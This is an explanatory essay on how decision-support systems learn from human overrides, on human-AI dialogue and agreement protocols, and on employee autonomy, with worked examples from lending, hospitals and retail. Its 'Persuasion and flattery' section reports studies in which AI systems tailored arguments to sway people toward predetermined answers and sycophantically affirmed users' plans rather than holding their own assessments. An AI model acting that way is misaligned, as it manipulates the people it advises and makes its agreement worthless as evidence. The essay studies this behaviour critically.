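| Context | She knows something that is missing from the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking his pills | The system's inputs |
| Judgment | She has the same facts as the system but disagrees about the treatment | The system's estimate of how good the treatment is |
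| Workflow | She agrees but has no time or staff to do it today | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | A clinic rule requires something else, such as a specialist's approval | The system's information about the clinic's rules |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the treatment | The estimate of her skill, and perhaps the support she gets |

Doctors don't label their overrides by type, so the system has to infer the type from their reasons, their past overrides and what their colleagues do. Singh and colleagues recommend assigning probabilities to the types instead of choosing one for each override.

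To learn from judgment overrides, the framework uses a formula for the probability that a doctor prefers her own action a′ to the recommendation r:

P(a′ preferred to r | s, c, κ) = σ(β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)]).

Here s is what the system knows about the patient, c is the clinic's payment contract, and κ is the doctor's skill at this kind of treatment, from 0 to 1. R is the value of an action, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The better a doctor's own action is than the recommendation, the more likely she is to prefer it. The strength of this tendency, β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, rises with her skill. If her action is better by one unit, a doctor with β = 2 will prefer it 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only 62% of the time. Developers use the same kind of formula to train language models on people's choices between two answers, but usually without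 a term for each person's skill.

The skill term is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, the loss of correct recommendations that many people find hard to carry out. Suppose a system correctly recommends that 50 family doctors start a heart-failure drug for suitable patients, but 35 decline and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they have never started this drug on their own. A system that counts every response equally will rate referral as better and stop recommending the drug.

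Giving skilled doctors more weight may not be enough to prevent suppression. In the proposed training method, β enters both the formula and the weight of each response, so a doctor's influence on which option wins is proportional to β². Suppose the 15 doctors who accept have β = 1 and the other 35 have β = 0.5. The drug then wins by 15 to 8.75 (35 × 0.25). But if the 35 have β = 0.8, referral wins by 22.4 to 15. In this example, the method avoids suppression only if the less skilled doctors' β is below about 0.65.

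Estimating skill is also circular, because the framework counts doctors as skilled if the system's current model predicts their choices well. If the model initially rates referral as better, the 35 will seem skilled and the 15 will not. A doctor who often has private information may also seem unskilled, because the model can't predict her overrides. Singh and colleagues would therefore base the first estimates of skill on credentials and experience, and reject any model whose top-rated treatments are associated with worse results for patients.

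All of this is a proposal that grew out of work at a single deployment. Singh and colleagues had not tested its predictions when they published it.

There is evidence, however, that a system trained on people's responses can learn to suppress good warnings. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained a model on nearly 3 million alerts at Vanderbilt to predict when staff would not accept one, then used its patterns to suggest when an alert should not appear. Of the 1,727 suggestions that passed their statistical filters, they counted 96 as helpful, because the hospital had already made a similar change or clinicians agreed with them. These 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts.

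Some of the other suggestions were dangerous. One would have turned off a warning to a psychiatric consultation department about patients who had screened positive for suicidal thoughts, because its staff seldom accepted the warning. Clinicians rejected it and thought the staff might need more training. The model had learnt only how people respond to alerts, so it could not distinguish an alert that doesn't help patients from a helpful one that people neglect.

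### Two hundred overrides in a chain of shops

Suppose a chain of 50 shops has a system that recommends how much of each product to order. In one month, the managers override 200 recommendations and give a short reason for most of them.

| Reason | Overrides | Type | What the chain should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match, street market or road closure nearby | 45 | Context | Add an input: a calendar of local events |
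| One-off news, such as a call from a coach company | 15 | Context | Add an input: the manager's own adjustment |
| The supplier sells cases of 12, but the system recommends 10 | 40 | Fault | Repair the rule: order whole cases |
| Head office requires a minimum display | 20 | Protocol | Repair the rule: include the minimum |
| "The forecast is too high" | 30 | Judgment | Compare the forecasts with sales before deciding |
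| No room in the stockroom this week | 25 | Workflow | Leave the forecast alone |
| A new manager is nervous about ordering fresh fish | 15 | Capability | Leave the forecast alone and train the manager |
| Blank or unreadable | 10 | Unknown | Leave the forecast alone |

Sixty of the overrides lead to a new input, 60 lead to a rule repair, and 50 lead to no change in the system. The other 30 need more evidence. The number of overrides is a poor guide to the work involved. A programmer can probably fix all 40 case-size problems with one line of code, while the calendar needs a data source for 50 towns. The framework has no type for software faults, though they were common among the hospital alerts discussed earlier.

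For the 30 disagreements about the forecast, the chain should compare each manager's order with customer demand, but sales don't always show demand. If the system recommended 100 units, the manager ordered 80 and customers bought 70, she was closer. If all 80 sold, demand might have been 81, which would make her closer, or 120, which would make the system closer. Excluding products that sold out would make the managers look more accurate than they were, because demand was highest for those products. The chain should include them and record demand as "at least 80".

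The chain should also test the calendar by comparing forecasts with and without it on all of last year's sales, including ordinary days and events that nobody mentioned. Managers override only for events they notice and expect to matter, so a test on the 45 overrides alone would exaggerate the calendar's value. If the calendar improves the forecasts, the chain can try it in ten randomly chosen shops before releasing it to all 50.

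### Asking for the adjustment as an input

The coach company's phone call won't appear on any calendar. For information like this, the chain can ask the manager only how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction, then use her answer as an input to the algorithm. Software then sets the weight her answer receives. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose this approach in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*.

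Let m be the system's forecast, q the manager's adjustment and b the weight that has worked best in past cases. The final forecast is

m + bq.

Suppose the true effects of managers' private information vary with a standard deviation of 20 units, their adjustments have a typical random error of 5, and the system is otherwise exact. The best weight is then 20² / (20² + 5²), or about 0.94, and the typical forecast error falls from 20 units to about 5. If the managers give a complete forecast instead, and the software treats its difference from m as the adjustment, that adjustment also includes their error about ordinary sales. If that error is typically 15 units, as in the earlier example, the best weight is about 0.62 and the typical forecast error falls only to about 12.

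Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that asking for the adjustment has no advantage if people are perfectly consistent. The advantage is larger when people are less consistent in how they use the algorithm's own data, and smaller when they are less consistent in how they use their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

An override takes full effect however good the person's past judgment has been. With an adjustment, the system sets the weight according to the person's record, so if a manager's adjustments have had no predictive value, their weight will end up near zero. But a manager who notices that the system halves her adjustments may start doubling them, and her past record will then no longer be a reliable guide to how much weight they should get.

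The weight can also vary with the type of case. In the X-ray study, Alur and colleagues used experts' judgment to distinguish between cases that look the same to the algorithm. A retailer could likewise give managers' adjustments more weight for new products than for bread.

### Errors that spread through retraining

If a lender retrains its system on clerks' decisions, the system can learn their prejudices. Suppose a few clerks often decline applicants who write poor English, even when the system recommends approval. After retraining, the system may recommend declining such applicants, making those clerks' bias standard practice across the office. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes a similar danger at an insurance company, where investigators could unconsciously bring their own biases to checking a model's fraud predictions.

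Giving more weight to experienced people's overrides may make the system more likely to copy a bias, because those people may share one. The best protection is to train on outcomes instead of decisions where possible, so that declining good borrowers counts as an error. The lender should also compare override rates for groups of applicants with similar recorded information. People who did not make the overrides should review each change before the lender releases it, as the clinicians did with the suicide alert.

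Training on outcomes is harder when overrides hide them, which is the selective labels problem again. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) reports a simulation in which retraining soon made the data representative of one group but took much longer for another. A lender can get some of the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the loans its clerks declined. This costs little if the sample is drawn from loans near the lender's break-even risk of one in six, and 200 such loans would be enough to estimate their default rate to within about five percentage points.

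Hospitals often can't randomise like this, so they have to compare patients whose doctors accepted a recommendation with similar patients whose doctors overrode it. This works badly for context overrides, because the fact that led the doctor to override is missing from the record and the comparison can't adjust for it.

Once a system stops making a recommendation, there may be no outcomes left to learn from. Singh and colleagues imagine a clinic whose doctors refer too few patients to cardiologists. The system learns from their overrides and recommends fewer referrals, so there are fewer overrides to learn from. The low override rate looks excellent, but some patients go without care they need. To catch this, the clinic has to keep a list of recommendations the system no longer makes, check them against medical guidelines and occasionally bring some back.

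Clerks who accept every recommendation cause a different problem. Suppose the lender's system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the clerks agree every time without reading the files. If the lender treats their decisions as correct answers, the system will appear perfect and the next version will learn the same 100 errors. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a model's output influences people's behaviour, which then enters the data used to refine the model. The lender could hide the recommendation in a random 5% of cases until the clerk has recorded her own decision. That would give it 50 independent opinions a week, including some from clerks who never override.

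A system can also apply feedback from one site too widely. At a hospital in one of the groups that Rubins and colleagues studied, a user complained about an alert prompting doctors to assign each patient to a primary team. The hospital was too small to have such teams, so the alert appeared for every patient. The group turned the alert off only at that hospital. Turning it off everywhere would have removed it from hospitals that needed it.

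The same problem arises with numbers. Suppose football matches raise a product's sales by 40 units on average at a shop beside a stadium, but by only 5 units across the chain. The system can combine the two figures:

estimate = w × (the shop's average) + (1 − w) × (the chain's average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across shops, σ is the standard deviation from one match to the next, and n is the number of matches the shop has had. If τ is 15 and σ is 20, the shop's estimate is about 18 units after one match and 29 after four. The system gradually learns the effect at this shop without predicting a crowd at every shop in the chain.

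### Systems that changed in response to overrides

Hospitals have the most experience repairing systems after overrides. Rubins and colleagues describe a heart-surgery alert whose list of beta blockers lacked carvedilol, much the same fault as in the Boston beta-blocker alert. One user's override comment revealed the omission, and adding the drug reduced the alerts by 97%.

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, began its search for malfunctioning alerts with override counts instead of comments. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts from the first half of 2023 and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff could therefore review the worst ones in a single session. Several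 existed mainly to satisfy regulations, so the hospital could not remove them just because staff often overrode them.

The panel could not explain why overrides of one alert had risen sharply in April 2023. The alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection on record. Analysts found no fault in the software, but interviews revealed that Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time. The alert was also interrupting bedside nurses, who thought the infection-control administrators should handle it. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently, and only to the administrators. They report an improvement but give no figures from before and after, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

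Evidence for more automatic learning in hospitals is also limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that software for suppressing alerts based on each prescriber's past responses has shown promise only in single-site studies.

A system that prices group tours for a city-owned tourism company makes classification easier by asking people to correct the step that went wrong. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model reads each order, usually a screenshot of a chat, and matches it to a branch of a decision tree built from the company's pricing policies. Ordinary software then calculates the price. Operators can override the system by choosing another branch of the tree, switching to another policy's tree, or correcting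 the facts about the order.

Override rates differed by level. In the second half of 2025, operators edited the list of attractions or services in 47.9% of 3,842 orders, mostly because customers had left something out or changed their plans. They switched products in another 2.8%. Among the remaining orders, they switched to another policy in 5.7%. In a subset where the facts and the policy were already right, the system chose the wrong unit price for 14.8% of products. It could not have avoided some of these errors, since a discount might depend on a military ID that the customer showed in person. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking such discounts as needing proof, so that the operator knows to ask for it.

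The company logs the overrides and uses them to improve the model's instructions. Handling an order now takes less than two minutes, down from about ten. The whole system produced this reduction, and Zhang and colleagues do not measure how much of it came from learning from overrides.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the benefit of learning from overrides in an experiment that didn't ask workers for their reasons. It took place in Alibaba warehouses, where an algorithm told workers which box to use for each order. Workers deviated for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they knew a better solution and sometimes because the instructions were too hard to carry out. In the second case, they wasted time before switching to a larger box.

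Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict these switches and had the system recommend a larger box from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among packages for which the model predicted a switch, the new algorithm reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%. Larger boxes may cost more, but according to WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), the time saved was worth more than the extra material.

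This seems to conflict with the advice to keep recommending the heart-failure drug, since in both cases people depart from a recommendation that they find hard to follow. The difference is in what happens when they depart from it. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, judge a recommendation r by the average cost of the actions a that people take in response:

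average cost of r = Σ P(a | r) × ℓ(a),

where ℓ(a) is the cost of an action and the sum covers every action people might take. Suppose it costs 60 cents to pack an order in a small box, 70 cents in a large one, and 90 cents if the worker tries the small box first and then switches. If workers switch with probability q, recommending the small box costs 60 + 30q cents on average. The large box is the better recommendation when q is above one third.

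With the original recommendation, 15 of the 50 doctors start the drug at once, whereas perhaps none would if the system recommended referral. The doctors who decline lose a few seconds, and their patients see a cardiologist, as they would have if the system had recommended referral. The original recommendation is therefore better, unless doctors see so many recommendations they can't follow that they stop reading them.

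Ma and colleagues tested their method only on simulated drivers, and it assumes that people's responses to each recommendation stay the same, but training can change them. Singh and colleagues propose showing an inexperienced doctor the patient's relevant test results and a dosing schedule next to the recommendation. If this training raised the number of doctors who start the drug from 15 to 30, a system that had already switched to recommending referral would never detect the increase.

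## Dialogue between the person and the system

Retraining a system on a clerk's reasons may help future applicants, but not the current one. If the clerk types "in hospital in March, has paid since", the screen will still show "decline". In a human-AI dialogue, the person and the system exchange more than one turn, and each can revise its assessment of the case. The system might prompt the clerk to say whether all the missed payments fell in March. If she answers that one was in January, the system might lower the applicant's estimated risk only a little.

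In two simpler arrangements, information moves in only one direction. With a one-way explanation, the system shows reasons for its recommendation, and the person can only accept or override it. With a one-way reason, the person explains her override, but the system can't use her explanation in the case at hand.

The argument for dialogue is that each side has facts the other lacks, so an exchange could lead to a better decision than either would make alone. The clerk knows about the phone call, and the system has data on thousands of past borrowers. Dialogue also depends less on premise 4, that people can tell when their private information matters, because the clerk only has to mention the call and the system can estimate how much it should count.

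### Why honest estimates should converge

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people's estimates of a probability must be equal if they start from the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates (each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on). This holds even if they have seen different facts, because an honest estimate is itself evidence. If a reliable system puts an applicant's risk higher than the clerk does, it has probably used something unfavourable that she hasn't seen, and she should raise her own estimate.

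Aumann's theorem doesn't describe how people reach agreement, and it assumes that they reason perfectly, which real staff don't do. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a protocol in which two parties exchange predictions and update them until they nearly agree.

1. The system sends its estimate of the risk.
2. The clerk takes this into account and sends her own estimate.
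3. The system revises its estimate in response and sends the new one.
4. They continue in turn until two successive estimates differ by less than a tolerance ε.
5. Both learn the outcome, and the next case begins.

Suppose the system knows whether an applicant's debts are rising, and the clerk knows whether he rang to explain a missed payment. The four possible combinations are equally common and have these default rates:

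| | He rang | He didn't ring | System's first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts rising | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Debts steady | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Clerk's estimate on her own | 6% | 34% | |

For example, the system sends 30% for an applicant with rising debts who rang. It would have sent 10% if his debts were steady, so the clerk can tell that they are rising, and she raises her estimate from 6% to 10% and sends that. She would have sent 50% if he hadn't rung, so the system can tell that he rang and move to 10% too. They agree after three messages, although neither has mentioned debts or a phone call. The loan is worth making because 10% is below the lender's break-even risk of one sixth. The system alone would have declined it, and so would a clerk who averaged 6% and 30% to get 18%.

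### The calibration condition and the number of messages

Instead of perfect reasoning, Collina and colleagues require each party to be what they call conversation calibrated. Take all the cases in which the clerk sends the estimate v just after the system has sent v′. Among those cases, the outcome Y must occur at the rate she gave:

average of Y, given her message v and the system's previous message v′ = v.

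For example, suppose the system estimates a 30% chance that an applicant will default, and the person then estimates 10%. Of all the applicants who receive this pair of estimates, 10% must default. The system's estimates must meet the same condition, and both the person and the system must meet it at every stage of the conversation.

This condition is enough to make long disagreements rare. When the clerk's calibrated 10% replaces the system's 30%, the average squared error in those cases falls by (0.30 − 0.10)², or 0.04. Any message that differs from the previous one by at least ε reduces the error by at least ε² on average. While more than a share δ of all cases remain in dispute, each message therefore lowers the average error over all cases by at least ε²δ. The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so all but a share δ of the cases reach agreement within about

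1 / (ε²δ) messages.

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 10% of cases left over, the worst-case limit is 1,000 messages. In the example, the system's first estimates have an average squared error of only 0.15, which lowers the limit to 150. The exchange took three messages.

Alternatively, each party can send only the action it would choose. The limit is then 1/(εδ) messages, or 100 at the same settings, where ε now measures how much worse one action is than another on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the system sends "decline", the clerk replies "approve", and the system changes to "approve". Her reply is an ordinary override, except that the system can respond to it.

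### Agreement without pooled information

A person and a system can agree and still miss something they would have found by sharing their facts. Suppose a loan application form names one of two local employers, and the applicant mentions one of them on the phone. If the names match, the applicant will repay, and if they don't, the application is fraudulent. The system has only the form, the clerk has only the call, and each name is equally common. Both put the risk at 50%, so they agree, although comparing the two names would show whether the application is fraudulent.

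In a follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) work out when exchanging predictions is enough. They set two conditions. First, whenever the combined information would predict better than a constant guess, one party's information alone must also do so, at least slightly. The employers' names fail this condition because each is useless without the other. Second, each party must make the best use of its own information given the latest messages, which is a stricter requirement than calibration. If both conditions hold, the final predictions over many cases are about as accurate as the best rule of a given type that uses both parties' facts. This works for linear rules, which add up a contribution from each fact as a scorecard adds up points.

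The follow-up also proves that the exchange is necessary in some situations, even when the best rules are linear, because no formula that combines the two parties' first predictions can match what they would achieve by pooling their facts. Software that merges one estimate from the clerk with one from the system may therefore lose information that a conversation would bring out.

Collina and colleagues present exchanging predictions as an alternative to explanations, which can mislead. But a lender might still want the parties to discuss facts, as the example of the employers' names shows. Stopping at the first agreement is also risky. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) points out that parties can fall in and out of agreement as they keep exchanging messages.

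### Conditions that employees may not meet

Many people aren't calibrated, as the fact-checkers' overconfidence showed. The system can correct some of these mistakes if they are consistent. Suppose the clerk always averages her estimate with the system's, so she replies with 18% instead of 10%. The system can learn from past cases that only 10% of applicants default when she sends 18% after its own 30%, so it answers with 10%. She averages again and sends 14%, which is low enough to approve the loan.

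The 2024 paper shows how to add this ability to any existing model, whoever it converses with. But calibration guarantees only that the system's answer is, on average, at least about as accurate as the clerk's last message, which is of little use if her messages are close to random.

The system may also need many cases to learn from. The number required for the proof grows with 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion at the settings above, before a constant factor. An office with 1,000 applications a week would need about 19,000 years to collect that many. The proof holds however the cases arise, so a real system could probably manage with far fewer, but the theory doesn't guarantee quick results for a lender.

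The protocol also assumes that both the clerk and the system receive the outcome of every case. But a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels, so no one can check the clerk's or the system's calibration on the applicants it declined.

Finally, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) notes that these protocols are for cooperative parties who state their true beliefs at every turn. A clerk who fears blame for a default may report a higher risk than she believes, and one who wants to help an applicant may report a lower one.

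### Explanations from the system alone

Most systems that give reasons don't hold a conversation, so there is more evidence about one-way explanations than about dialogue. These explanations often change how frequently people follow recommendations without helping them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others also saw its written rationales. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI also made better decisions, so the added compliance was partly beneficial. Adding rationales increased compliance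 further without further improving decisions. The researchers also found some evidence that the rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

Employees at the fashion company Tapestry followed an algorithm less when they could see how it worked. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown describes a study of the employees who decide how many products to send to each shop. For half of their decisions, they received recommendations from a simple weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received them from a machine-learning model that was much harder to understand and used 16 weeks of sales, as well as promotions and holidays.

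Employees overruled the simple algorithm more often than the complex one. They made up stories about why it had produced a number and came to believe that it was wrong. These overrides led to more empty shelves and lower revenue, even where the two algorithms performed about equally well. Ease of understanding may not explain the whole difference, because employees also knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model.

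This result can be reconciled with the earlier finding that a list of an algorithm's features helped people use their private information. A manager can see from such a list what the forecast leaves out, but when she is shown a simple formula, she is also tempted to dispute how it uses the data it has.

An explanation can change which recommendations people override. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl in which an AI used short biographies to predict whether people were teachers or professors. Participants saw which words had influenced each prediction and could then override it. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to do so when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words such as "research". They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.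 A prediction can be correct even if it relies partly on a word it shouldn't use.

Some people prefer not to see an explanation of an AI's recommendation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a loan experiment by Alex Chan in which 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000. An AI rated one borrower's risk of default at under 10% and the other's at over 90%. Participants could ask for an explanation, which might have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. Many chose not to, most often when their bonus depended on repayment. Chan thinks people avoid information that would make a decision harder or morally uncomfortable. With predictions this far apart, an explanation would also seldom have changed which loan looked more likely to earn the bonus. Either way, a lender can't assume that its clerks will read explanations just because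 they are available.

### From negotiation to conversation

People sometimes respond to a recommendation as if they were negotiating, even when the system can't reply. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while choosing treatments for four patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For three patients, they saw an AI's recommendation about intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers picked cases in which the AI disagreed with what clinicians had usually done.

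Singh and colleagues summarise the study's four patterns of behaviour as ignoring the AI, relying on it, considering it and negotiating with it. They equate negotiating with modifying a recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. For one patient, the AI recommended more fluids and more vasopressors. A clinician could give the fluids and leave the vasopressors unchanged, as most of the senior doctors who saw this patient without the AI did. But the AI couldn't defend or revise its vasopressor recommendation, so the clinician had to work out any compromise alone.

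The clinicians rated the AI about 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they also saw which measurements had most influenced its assessment of the patient. The study could measure agreement and confidence, but not whether the explanation improved treatment decisions, because there was no known right answer for these patients.

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a system that could reply to its users, combining a simple statistical model with GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than those of 2026. Participants predicted whether a US university would admit each of four applicants. They first recorded how much they thought each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The system then showed its own figures, pointed out the disagreements and discussed them with the participant.

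The system could also change its mind. Let A be its figure for an attribute and H the participant's. U is the system's uncertainty and S is the strength of the participant's argument, which GPT-3.5 scored for qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence (both run from 0 to 1). The new figure was

[(1 − U) × A + S × H] / (1 − U + S).

Suppose the system estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to his chances, while the participant estimates that they subtract 5. If U and S are both 0.5, the system changes its estimate to +4. This method gives more influence to people who argue well, whether or not their past arguments have helped to predict outcomes. It also ignores any overlap in the evidence behind the two estimates.

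The experiment had usable data from 153 participants. Those who discussed the cases with the AI were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who saw only its prediction and a conventional explanation. The discussion group followed 47% of the AI's wrong recommendations, while the other group followed 65%. But the discussion group wasn't significantly more accurate than people who worked without AI.

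Ma and colleagues chose hard cases on which the AI was right only about half of the time, so the participants gained a lot by resisting it. When the AI was right, participants in the discussion group rejected its recommendation 32% of the time, and those given the explanation rejected it 29% of the time. If these rates stayed the same with a better AI, the advantage of discussion would disappear once the AI was right in about 86% of cases, and the lender's system is right in 90%. People would probably respond differently to a better AI, but the experiment doesn't show that discussion would help the lender's clerks.

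Conversation did less well in a loan experiment reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025). The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Other groups could also look through explanations on a dashboard, request them from a scripted chatbot, or discuss them freely with an assistant built on GPT-4.

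The groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, ranging from 62% with the prediction alone to 67% with one version of the scripted chatbot. But the assistant made people much more likely to abandon correct decisions. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those who saw only the prediction kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the GPT-4 assistant. People who used the assistant also had a less accurate idea of which facts most influenced the AI's predictions than people who used the other explanations. He and colleagues suggest that fluent answers gave them a false sense of understanding.

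However, participants in both experiments had only the information on the screen, which the AI also had. So neither experiment tests the main argument for dialogue, that a person can give the system information it lacks and the system will use it well.

### Persuasion and flattery

A conversation gives a system that is wrong more chances to persuade. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and the evidence didn't clearly favour any ranking. When the AI fitted its arguments to a participant's background and values, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Participants who heard the fitted arguments also moved further towards the AI's ranking, but they didn't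 rate its advice as more correct or trustworthy. Asking employees whether they trust a system may therefore not show an organisation how much it influences them.

The opposite danger is that the system gives way to the person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole prize to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as those suggested by human advisers. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged them outright.

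Participants found the model much more convincing than the human advisers, but their final donations didn't differ significantly from those of people who had talked to a person or to nobody. Donating is partly a matter of values, so they had less reason to change their minds than in a prediction task. The model also adapted readily to the person, which is worrying for the lender. Agreement between a clerk and the system is evidence of a good decision only if neither would have changed position without a good reason. If the system endorses a clerk's worthless hunch, the two agree without exchanging any useful information.

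Longer conversations can also make a system less accurate. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight language models in four domains and found that spreading a task over several turns lowered their average accuracy by 36 percentage points. When the user also proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell by another 8 points. A clerk could cause this kind of error by raising the idea of a guarantor and then dropping it. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding test, so the problem is not inevitable. A lender could have the system list the facts it is using before its final recommendation, so that the clerk can correct them.

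The effect of persuasion on errors depends on the quality of the overrides it prevents. In the lender's week of 40 good overrides and 100 worthless hunches, a system that talked the clerks out of half of each kind would reduce errors from about 148 to about 124. But in an office with 40 good overrides and only 20 hunches, the same system would raise errors from about 78 to about 89. The better the clerks' judgment, the more the system has to respond to their facts instead of just defending its recommendation.

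The lender can check for this by recording the clerk's decision before and after each conversation and comparing both with the outcome, if there is one. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) proposes an algorithm that enforces rules set by the user over a series of conversations. A lender might want to limit how often clerks change a correct decision to a wrong one after a conversation.

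### The time a conversation takes

Conversations of this kind take about four minutes. In the admissions experiment, participants spent a median of 236 seconds on each decision when they discussed it with the AI, 33 seconds when they saw its explanation and 23 seconds when they worked alone. The donation chats with ChatGPT lasted 4.1 minutes on average. In the loan experiment, the whole session took 62 minutes for people with the GPT-4 assistant and 22 minutes for those who saw only the prediction, a difference of about four minutes per loan.

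At that rate, discussing all 1,000 of the lender's weekly applications would take about 67 hours, more than one and a half full-time jobs. Most of that time would go on cases in which the clerk and the system agreed. Limiting dialogue to the 140 cases in which a clerk wanted to override the system would reduce the total to about nine hours, or less than two hours per clerk. A hospital would have to be more selective, since a doctor who overrides dozens of alerts a day can't spend four minutes on each.

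Limiting dialogue to disagreements answers most of the objection about time, but it creates two problems. A busy clerk may accept a recommendation she doubts just to avoid the conversation, as she might to avoid writing a reason. She may also agree with the system only because she has combined its estimate badly with her own. In the earlier example, a clerk who averages 6% and 30% declines the applicant, as the system recommends, and no conversation starts. The lender can prevent this by asking her to decide before she sees the recommendation. She would then approve him based on her own information, and the disagreement would be visible.

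## Employee autonomy

A clerk who records her own decision before she sees the recommendation also keeps practising her judgement. That is one of several things people mean by autonomy, so Premise 6, that the power to correct the system preserves employees' autonomy, can be true in some senses and false in others.

Formal authority, or discretion, is an employee's right to decide a case. Real influence is the difference she makes to the outcome. A feeling of control is her sense of being in charge, and skill is her ability to judge a case well without the system's help. She can have any one of these without the other three.

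Even with the authority to approve or reject every loan, a newly hired credit officer will probably approve whatever is at the top if the system has ranked the applications and marked one option as the default, and the deadline is close. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, argues that much of the choice has then been made before anyone clicks "approve". Authority also means little if nobody can tell when a score is wrong. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, notes that lenders have limited ability to recognise a faulty score and override it.

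Front-desk staff often influence decisions they have no authority to make. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found that in bank lending they guide customers through the application and do much more than record data. An employee who suggests adding proof of a second income may change the decision without knowing how the bank makes it.

Employees can feel in control of decisions without having any influence over them. If a supervisor always reverses a clerk's overrides and never tells her, she may feel in charge for years. Employees can also lose control while they still have the skill to exercise it. When a bank automates its lending decisions, an experienced lender doesn't immediately lose her skill, but she can no longer use it in her job.

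### Small adjustments and early authority

People seem to need very little influence over an algorithm to feel better about it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

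The size of the permitted adjustment had little effect on whether participants chose the model. In a second experiment, 47% of participants chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could change them by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could change them by only 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that these small freedoms improved accuracy because they persuaded people to use a model that was more accurate than they were. But an employer can often impose the model. In the first round of a third experiment, participants could not choose their method. Those who had to use the forecasts unchanged did significantly better than those who could adjust them freely, and about as well as those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles. For an employer that can impose its system,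 the benefit of allowing small adjustments is therefore mostly that employees like them. Participants who could adjust the forecasts, with or without a limit, were more satisfied and thought better of the model afterwards. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to adjust it.

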